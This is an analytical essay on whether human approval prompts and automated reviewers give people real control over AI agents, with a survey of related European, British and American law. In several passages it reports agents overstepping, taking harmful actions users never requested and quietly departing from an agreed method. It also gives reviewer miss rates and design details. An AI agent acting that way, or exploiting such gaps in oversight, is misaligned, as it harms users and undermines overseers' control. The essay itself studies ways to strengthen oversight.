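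The drawback of showing the approver fewer actions is that she can't refuse the ones she doesn't see. Suppose she would catch 13.6% of harmful actions if the agent asked about everything, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and that a sorting system shows her 80% of the harmful ones. She then stops more harmful actions with the sorting system if she catches over 17% of those she sees. That should be easy if fewer prompts really restore her attention.

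One experiment gives reason to doubt that it does. The 34 people described earlier, who answered 18 requests during a simulated day, were one of three groups in Yan's study. For a second group of 44, an AI model had decided beforehand which requests to show. It let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Even so, this group stopped 54% of the seven, compared with 60% in the group that answered every request. The difference is small enough to be chance.

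The second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, as the theory predicts. But the sorting had mostly removed harmless requests, which are probably the quickest to answer, so people may not have looked any harder at the rest. Eighteen prompts are also too few to exhaust anyone. The experiment suggests that good sorting can remove nearly half the prompts with little loss of safety, but it doesn't show that people become more vigilant as a result.

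Someone also has to decide which actions count as risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had three AI personas label its 125 actions. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the personas were all language models, this result shows how much an attitude to risk can change the labels, but not how much real reviewers disagree.

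People may find it easier to agree on what an action does. Yan asked three people to sort 120 software tools by consequence, such as deleting something or spending money, and their agreement was about 0.88 on similar scales. An AI classifier then sorted the same tools. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. When it classified ten difficult tools again, it gave five of them different labels.

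Even perfect sorting by consequence can only ensure that the owner sees every payment. She still has to find the bad one, because the agent would use the same tool to pay Harlow Timber or a fraudster. Whoever decided which actions need her approval, usually the developer, has real authority over the actions she never sees.

### Approving the plan

When the owner reviews a plan, she can compare it with what she wants, which she already knows. In the model, her chance of being informed about her own goals is close to 1 before she makes any effort, while her chance of knowing whether the agent read a delivery note correctly is close to zero. The model therefore predicts that she will have real authority over the goals and the agent will have real authority over how to pursue them. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is consistent with owners having real authority over goals, although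 it has other possible explanations.

A biology lab case illustrates the second half. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists who were testing how well coding agents do ordinary lab work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The obvious plan was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies, but one agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists noticed the problem only when they checked the agent's method.

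Nobody in the lab approved a plan in advance, so this isn't a test of plan approval. But a scientist who had approved the obvious plan would have had the same problem, because the agent departed from it while carrying it out.

The scientist could try to regain control by writing a more detailed plan. The lab argued over how much of the method to include in its instructions to the agent. Detailed instructions left the agent less room to go wrong, but they moved much of the work back to the scientist. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions and used more computing power with detailed ones. Passi and Singh conclude that spelling out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

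An easier remedy is to ask for a result that would look wrong if the work were wrong. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should move in opposite phase when the fly walks, so a glance at the plot was enough to catch some mistakes. The workshop owner could likewise require a list showing how many boards she ordered, how many arrived and how many the agent proposes to pay for. If the list showed 40, 34 and 40, she would see that the agent was proposing to pay for six boards that had not arrived. Such checks catch only certain errors, and the fly plot would still look right if the software shifted every label by one video frame.

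### Rules written in advance

A standing rule lets the owner decide when nobody is interrupting her, and it spreads her effort over many cases. Five minutes spent on a rule that settles 200 payments comes to 1.5 seconds per payment. But she has to foresee the cases. The theory predicts that she gains real authority over those she foresees, while the agent, or whoever wrote its defaults, keeps control of the rest.

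Yan used a third group to test whether ordinary people can use rules this way. The study recruited American adults in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in software, and analyzed results from 113 people. Before the simulated day began, the 35 people in this group chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Their rules then applied to the same 18 actions the other groups faced.

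| | Answered every request | AI sorted the requests | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their rate of stopping unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every request (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with AI sorting, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

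Most of the rules people wrote postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask," 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow." Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 unrequested actions still led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

The rules that decided without asking stopped 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they covered (67%), while people who had chosen "ask" stopped 33% of those referred to them. Part of that gap must reflect who chose "never," since cautious people would probably also have refused a prompt. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

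The difficulty of foreseeing cases also can't fully explain why people chose "ask." Every request to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have given complete protection without blocking anything the task needed. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never," while 23 chose "ask." But they couldn't have known in advance that every request would go beyond the task, and someone who expects a good reason to arise later may sensibly choose "ask."

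It is harder to explain why people who wrote rules then approved more of the requests they saw. People who had written "never" for a kind of action saw no requests for it, so those who did see such requests may have been more permissive. That could explain the higher approval rate but not the lower total protection, because the total also counts the actions that "never" blocked. Perhaps people felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data are not enough to tell. The study added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

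People often make standing rules in the middle of a task rather than at a calm moment, by clicking "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks keep widening what the agent may do, and that nothing in current products systematically narrows it again. Tomašev and colleagues propose permissions that expire when the task ends, and that the system withdraws if the agent's record deteriorates.

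How the product enforces a rule matters as much as what the rule permits. Ordinary software can check exactly whether a payment exceeds $500 or a file is outside a folder. But many products let users write instructions in plain English, which the agent interprets. Wang and colleagues consider this little better than asking the agent to promise to behave. The owner's ban on new account numbers gives her real authority only if the payment system enforces it.

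### Several approvers

Suppose the workshop has several owners who share its profits equally, and the agent sends each payment to all of them. Aghion and Tirole consider n such principals and treat the group as informed if any one of them is. Each now chooses effort so that

(1 − E)^(n−1) × (1 − αe)B/n = g′(E)

The condition differs from the single-principal condition in two ways. An owner who investigates keeps only 1/n of the gain, and her work matters only if no other owner has already found the answer, which has probability (1 − E)^(n−1). Both differences give her a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

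Aghion and Tirole show that free riding makes the group as a whole check less if the marginal cost of effort doesn't rise too steeply. The example below again uses an AI agent with α = 0.6 and e = 5/6. In the middle column, each owner's marginal cost is 108E³ instead of 3E, so a quick look is easy but a thorough one is exhausting. In the last column, the marginal cost is 3E again, but each owner would bear the full loss from a bad decision.

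| Number of approvers | Shared stakes, effort cost rises gradually | Shared stakes, effort cost rises steeply | Full stakes for each, effort cost rises gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% | 33% |

The figures are the chance that at least one approver is informed. In the first column, adding two approvers slightly lowers this chance. More approvers help when a light check by several people is much easier than a thorough one by a single person, or when each approver has as much to lose as if she were deciding alone. A company could create the second condition by making one person answerable for the quantity on an invoice and another for the account number, so that neither can assume the other has checked.

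The benefit also depends on how the system combines their answers. Suppose two people would each independently catch 13.6% of harmful requests. Together they stop 25% if either can refuse a request, but only 2% if the first click on Allow approves it. When either can refuse, the second person still adds protection unless relying on each other lowers each person's detection rate below about 7%.

People who see the same brief prompt will tend to miss the same things, so real pairs would do worse than this calculation suggests. None of the experiments with AI agents described so far had two people approve the same request, so this is the least tested of the six predictions. If the prediction is right, adding approvers without dividing their duties leaves the agent with about as much real authority as before.

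### An automated reviewer

Aghion and Tirole describe owners who hand unpleasant decisions, such as layoffs, to a manager whose aims lie between theirs and the workers', which reassures the workers and encourages their initiative. An AI agent doesn't need this reassurance. An automated reviewer is useful instead because it can examine each request with little effort and without fatigue. The theory predicts that its decisions will be better informed than a hurried approver's, and that real authority will pass to the reviewer and to whoever sets its criteria.

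As Anthropic explains in its engineering post, auto mode, its reviewer for Claude Code, allows actions that only read or search, and edits to files within the project, without examining them. It reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. The reviewer sees what the user has written and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It checks each action against more than twenty rules, such as one against mass deletion, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for.

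It does this in two passes. The first is quick and errs toward blocking, and the second is slower and reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. The tests included only 52 real cases of overstepping, so the true miss rate with both passes could be from about 9% to 30%.

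Anthropic therefore chose to miss more harmful actions to interrupt people less. Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the reviewer now blocks about 40 instead of 850. Most users would probably agree with that choice, but a user whose agent can reach a payroll database might not. The developer now makes this trade-off for all users, whereas each approver used to make it herself when she decided how carefully to read.

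Users can adjust the criteria by listing the systems they trust and by adding rules or exceptions, but the instructions on how to interpret an action and what counts as the user's consent are the same for everyone. Users also can't override some of the reviewer's refusals while auto mode is on. For example, the reviewer is designed to refuse to let confidential code be sent outside the company, even when the user asks for it. To send the code, she must switch modes or run the command herself.

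When OpenAI's reviewer for Codex is in use, the user loses some of her formal authority as well as her real authority. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, she can approve an action that the reviewer has refused, but this allows only one more attempt, and the reviewer may refuse again after taking her approval into account. If her company has written its own review criteria, they override hers.

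| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Repeated refusals | After three in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets approval prompts again | After three in a row or ten of the last fifty, the agent's turn ends |

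For invoice 2207, a reviewer that sees only the owner's instructions and the proposed payment cannot know that six boards are missing. A reviewer that also sees the files the agent opened could notice the number on the delivery note, if the agent had opened it.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer allowed 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. The refusal rate is higher than the 83% Anthropic reported, but this doesn't show which reviewer is better, because invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

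### What the flagged sessions show

In October, two months after making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on the same subscription plans, so the design is spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic had supported the August change with the experiment on paid testers and a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, defined as at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

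These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm. Auto mode looks worse overall if its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. Auto mode sessions may well run longer, which would give the systems more to flag but also the agent more chances to do harm.

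Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may differ in experience or in what they were working on. Manual sessions keep the broad standing rules that auto mode suspends, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. That harm would be evidence against permissive rules rather than human review. The comparison is still useful because it concerns real work, where people had something to lose, and its result agrees with the experiment's. Together they make it likely that auto mode protects a typical Claude Code user better than the prompts she clicks through, but they are much weaker evidence about a user who reads her prompts.

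### The case for still asking a person

Wang and colleagues argue that people are still indispensable. Instructions such as "fix this bug" are too vague to judge an action against, and sometimes only the user has the missing information. No reviewer, however capable, can work out whether the owner promised Harlow Timber on the phone to pay for all forty boards at once. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%.

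The mistakes Anthropic found in its own reviewer support this. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user could have said at once whether they had agreed to that, without any technical investigation.

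This is an argument for asking people what they want rather than having them approve each command. Wang and colleagues' examples of reliable human control include a rule limiting an agent to one folder, which needs no prompt. The theory also supports this approach. A person has real authority where she knows more than the agent does, so asking about her intentions uses her knowledge better than asking her to judge a shell command. The exception is high-stakes changes to live systems, where a careful expert may well catch what the reviewer misses.

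Passi and Singh think that developers rely on prompts partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They think people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. A complete record isn't enough, because it can be too long to follow. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about where American presidents were born. Passi and Singh would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want companies to give reviewers time, training and the power to stop an agent or make it redo its work.

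In the model, the first proposal makes review easier and the second pays for more of it. Both should increase the person's real authority, and the interface experiments described earlier partly support this prediction for the first. Passi and Singh base their recommendations on fieldwork and argument, and haven't tested whether these help people catch more errors.

Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the task by dividing it until a person or a test can verify each piece. At certain points when one agent passes work to another, it would have to either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask the user for new authority. Under the first option, whoever is responsible for the agent has a reason to check the work, and the user no longer has to follow a chain of agents she can't see. This proposal is also untested, and it assumes that whoever is responsible for the agent can pay.

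Passi and Singh also want developers and the companies that use agents to share responsibility for oversight with users. If they shared it without dividing the tasks, each party could rely on the others to check, which would invite the free riding that Aghion and Tirole describe. It works better if each party is responsible for the tasks it can do with the least effort. The payment company can compare this month's account number with last month's, the agent's developer can show the number of boards delivered beside the number billed, and the owner can decide whether to pay for boards that haven't arrived.

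## How the law treats approval without real review

Suppose the workshop owner advertises for a joiner and asks the agent to sort 80 applications. It proposes turning down 70 of them, and she presses Allow without opening any. If a rejected applicant asks who decided, the owner could answer that she did, because she had the final say, or that the agent did, because she knew nothing about the applicants. The answer matters because some protections in European law apply only when a machine decides.

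### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online credit refusals and recruitment without human intervention as examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

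The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA, makes it harder to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its weighting of the factors secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

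The CJEU held that producing the score was a decision under Article 22 if it played "a determining role" in whether the applicant got credit. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation. The applicant couldn't get an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how the score was calculated.

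The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the Court looked at what determined the outcome. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' reliance on it. That finding is a kind of approval rate, so it can't show whether the banks' staff investigated applicants or just followed the score.

By the same reasoning, the agent's list of 70 rejections could count as the decision if the owner nearly always accepts such lists. Article 22 wouldn't help her with invoice 2207, though, because it protects people from decisions about themselves, not from their own agents' actions.

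### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human reviewers more directly, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software first applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's results.

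The lower court had accepted Uber's review process as meaningful human intervention. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court relied on Uber's statement that specialists investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before closing an account. On paper, this was a strong safeguard, because either specialist could prevent the closure.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had used that power. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver after a temporary block and based their decision on that conversation. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act." The court found that Uber had breached Article 22 in the cases of three of the four drivers.

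The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so it was plausible that a human had really been involved. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software doesn't, and so, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, gives the principal a chance of becoming informed. A second employee reading the same fraud alert may add very little. But the interview doesn't prove that the driver could have changed anyone's mind. To show that, Uber would have needed cases in which an interview had cleared a driver, or tests with alerts it knew to be false.

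Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that besides closing accounts, the court also treated assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. But the court limited the right to an explanation of the software to wholly automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Under the court's reading, a driver who gets a genuine human review may lose the right to learn how the software scored him. The EU's AI Act has since reduced this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision.

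In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other account closures and suspensions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says that no human had been involved. Uber told reporters that it would challenge the fine and that its current policies include human review, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). It also denies ever having automated permanent closures, Euronext reports. The fine gives companies a strong reason to have a person give final approval, even without reviewing the decision, but it doesn't settle how much review is enough.

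### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's behavior or characteristics. The rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

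The Act also made the test less important. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards," according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A British employer can therefore automate many decisions as long as it tells people and lets them contest the result. It has less reason to hire someone just to click "approve," although tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

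The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is the regulator's draft guidance on the new rules, published for consultation in March 2026. According to an article on the legal website Chambers, the regulator expects that in recruitment a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. The workshop owner meets both conditions when she rejects 70 applicants unread, because the prompt appears before the rejections take effect and she can press Refuse. She would fail only the further requirement that her involvement be active and genuine.

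That last requirement is the hardest to apply. In a May 2026 assessment of the draft's likely effects, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Edwin Coe expects after the final guidance.

### Would an approval prompt satisfy the AI Act?

The GDPR regulates how organizations make decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate to the circumstances.

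| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What a prompt with two buttons gives them |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice anomalies | Very little |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing, unless the prompt or their training covers it |
| Interpret its output correctly | Only as much as the facts on the screen allow |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to refuse this action, but not to reverse earlier ones |
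| Interrupt the system | A pause at this step, but no way to stop between prompts |

So an approval prompt alone would probably not be enough. The agent would have to show the owner why it proposed rejecting each applicant, along with the relevant parts of the application, and let her stop it at any time.

Better prompts might satisfy the designers' duty even if nobody read them. Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are able to do, and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a company planted errors to test its reviewers and they approved every one, it would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective. But the Act doesn't explicitly require such tests, and being aware of automation bias doesn't make someone immune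 to it.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The separate checks guard against the free riding described earlier.

These duties have not yet started. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as filtering job applications or scoring consumers' credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying a timber supplier isn't on the list, so even after those dates Article 14 wouldn't require the owner's payment prompts to show the delivery note.

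### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example of fast sign-off comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. The article described PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether a test or procedure was on its list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch.

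Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending even thirty seconds on each claim would have taken 2,500 hours.

No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these figures are strong evidence that individual review didn't happen. They don't show how many denials were wrong, since simply comparing codes may often give the right answer under a policy. But few mistakes were likely to be caught later. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

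Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. The company also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That fairly answers the charge of withholding treatment, but a patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled only on whether the claims were legally adequate, so the ruling didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

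Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care on medical grounds. A licensed clinician must make that decision and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Because the law specifies what the clinician must consider, it is harder to satisfy with a click than a rule that requires only a doctor's signature.

### When an unread approval binds the approver

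These rules protect outsiders, such as job applicants and patients, from approvals given without real review, but the law often gives the approver less protection. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If the workshop's agent orders forty boards, the owner can't get out of the contract just by showing that she never read the approval prompt.

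Under the Restatement of Agency, the summary of American law on which Kolt relies, approving an unauthorized act after it has happened doesn't bind a person who lacked important facts and didn't realize it. By analogy, an owner misled by the note on invoice 2207 would have a better excuse than one who knew she hadn't looked. The analogy is loose, since these rules were written for human agents and companies, and an approval prompt asks for permission before the act.

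Kolt lists who should be liable for harm caused by an AI agent among the pressing open questions. A California statute in force since January 2026 answers a small part of that question by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they acted reasonably or that something else caused the harm. An owner who approved an agent's harmful email therefore couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but the statute leaves open whether approving it unread was careless. The court cases described here also leave this open, because none concerns a user who approved an AI agent's harmful act.

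### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that such people may get more than their share of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame despite having little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

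One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The note that invoice 2207 matches the order creates a similar problem, because it contains only the agent's conclusion.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 supports both Elish and those who would hold the human responsible. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators faulted the driver's inattention but also Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. The driver had control, with a duty to watch and the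 ability to brake, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours while very little happened.

The opposing view is that approvers will review more if they have to pay for the harm they let through. Suppose one action in 1,000 does $2,000 of damage to someone else, for example by emailing a customer's private details to a stranger. As in the earlier example, a thirty-second review costs the approver $0.50 of her time and catches half of the harmful actions. The review gains her nothing if she isn't liable, but if she is fully liable, it saves her an average of $1.00, which is more than it costs her.

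Suppose the prompt leaves out the important facts, so the same review catches only 5% of harmful actions. Reviewing an action saves her an average of $0.10 in damages but still costs $0.50, so she approves everything unread and pays an average of $2.00 per action in damages. Liability compensates the victims but doesn't lead her to review anything. It might lead her to stop using the agent, which would be a good result if the agent saves her less than the harm it causes.

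A rule based on negligence might not hold her liable at all. Under a well-known American test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, a person is careless if she skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Skipping a thirty-second review of this prompt would not be careless under that test, because the review costs five times as much as the harm it prevents. The victim would then need a claim against someone else, most obviously the developer who wrote the prompt.

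Splitting the damages could give both the approver and the developer a reason to act. Suppose the approver pays 60% and the developer 40%, and the developer can improve the prompt so that a review catches half of the harmful actions again. Reviewing now saves the approver $0.60 in damages for $0.50 of effort, so she does it. The harm that gets through falls from $2.00 to $1.00 per action, and the developer's share falls from $0.80 to $0.40. If the approver paid less than half, she would stop reading and the better prompt would be wasted. The right split depends on figures that a court would rarely know this precisely.

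### Making liability follow real authority

Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss who should pay when a subordinate harms an outsider. They cite a standard legal argument that the principal should be responsible if she had the power to intervene and the subordinate couldn't pay. An AI agent has no money, so that argument always favors holding some person or company responsible. Taken alone, it could justify making the approver pay for any harm caused by actions she had the right to stop.

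They then describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should also reflect real authority. Directors or parent companies would bear more responsibility if they oversaw only a few activities or subsidiaries, because they could have known more about each one. By the same reasoning, someone who approves one large payment a week would be more responsible for a mistake than a clerk who answers hundreds of prompts a day.

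In the earlier calculation, an approver had a one in six chance of being informed about a single request, but only a one in sixty chance for each of ten requests. If her share of a $3,000 loss matched those chances, she would pay $500 in the first case and $50 in the second. A court shouldn't use that formula directly, because an approver could reduce her liability by accepting more requests than she could handle. A better approach is to base her share on how much she could have learned with reasonable effort, and to charge the rest to whoever set her workload and designed her screen. That might be the employer if the approver is a clerk, but would mostly be the developer in the workshop owner's case.

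Aghion and Tirole warn in a footnote that if owners are liable for everything inside their firms, they may split off risky activities even when keeping them together would work better. They say this seems to have happened in the United States after new environmental liability rules. Developers could respond to liability for AI agents in a similar way. If a developer had to pay only for actions that no one had approved, it could easily protect itself by asking the user to approve everything. Courts could remove that advantage by considering what the approval prompt showed, as well as whether the user clicked Allow.
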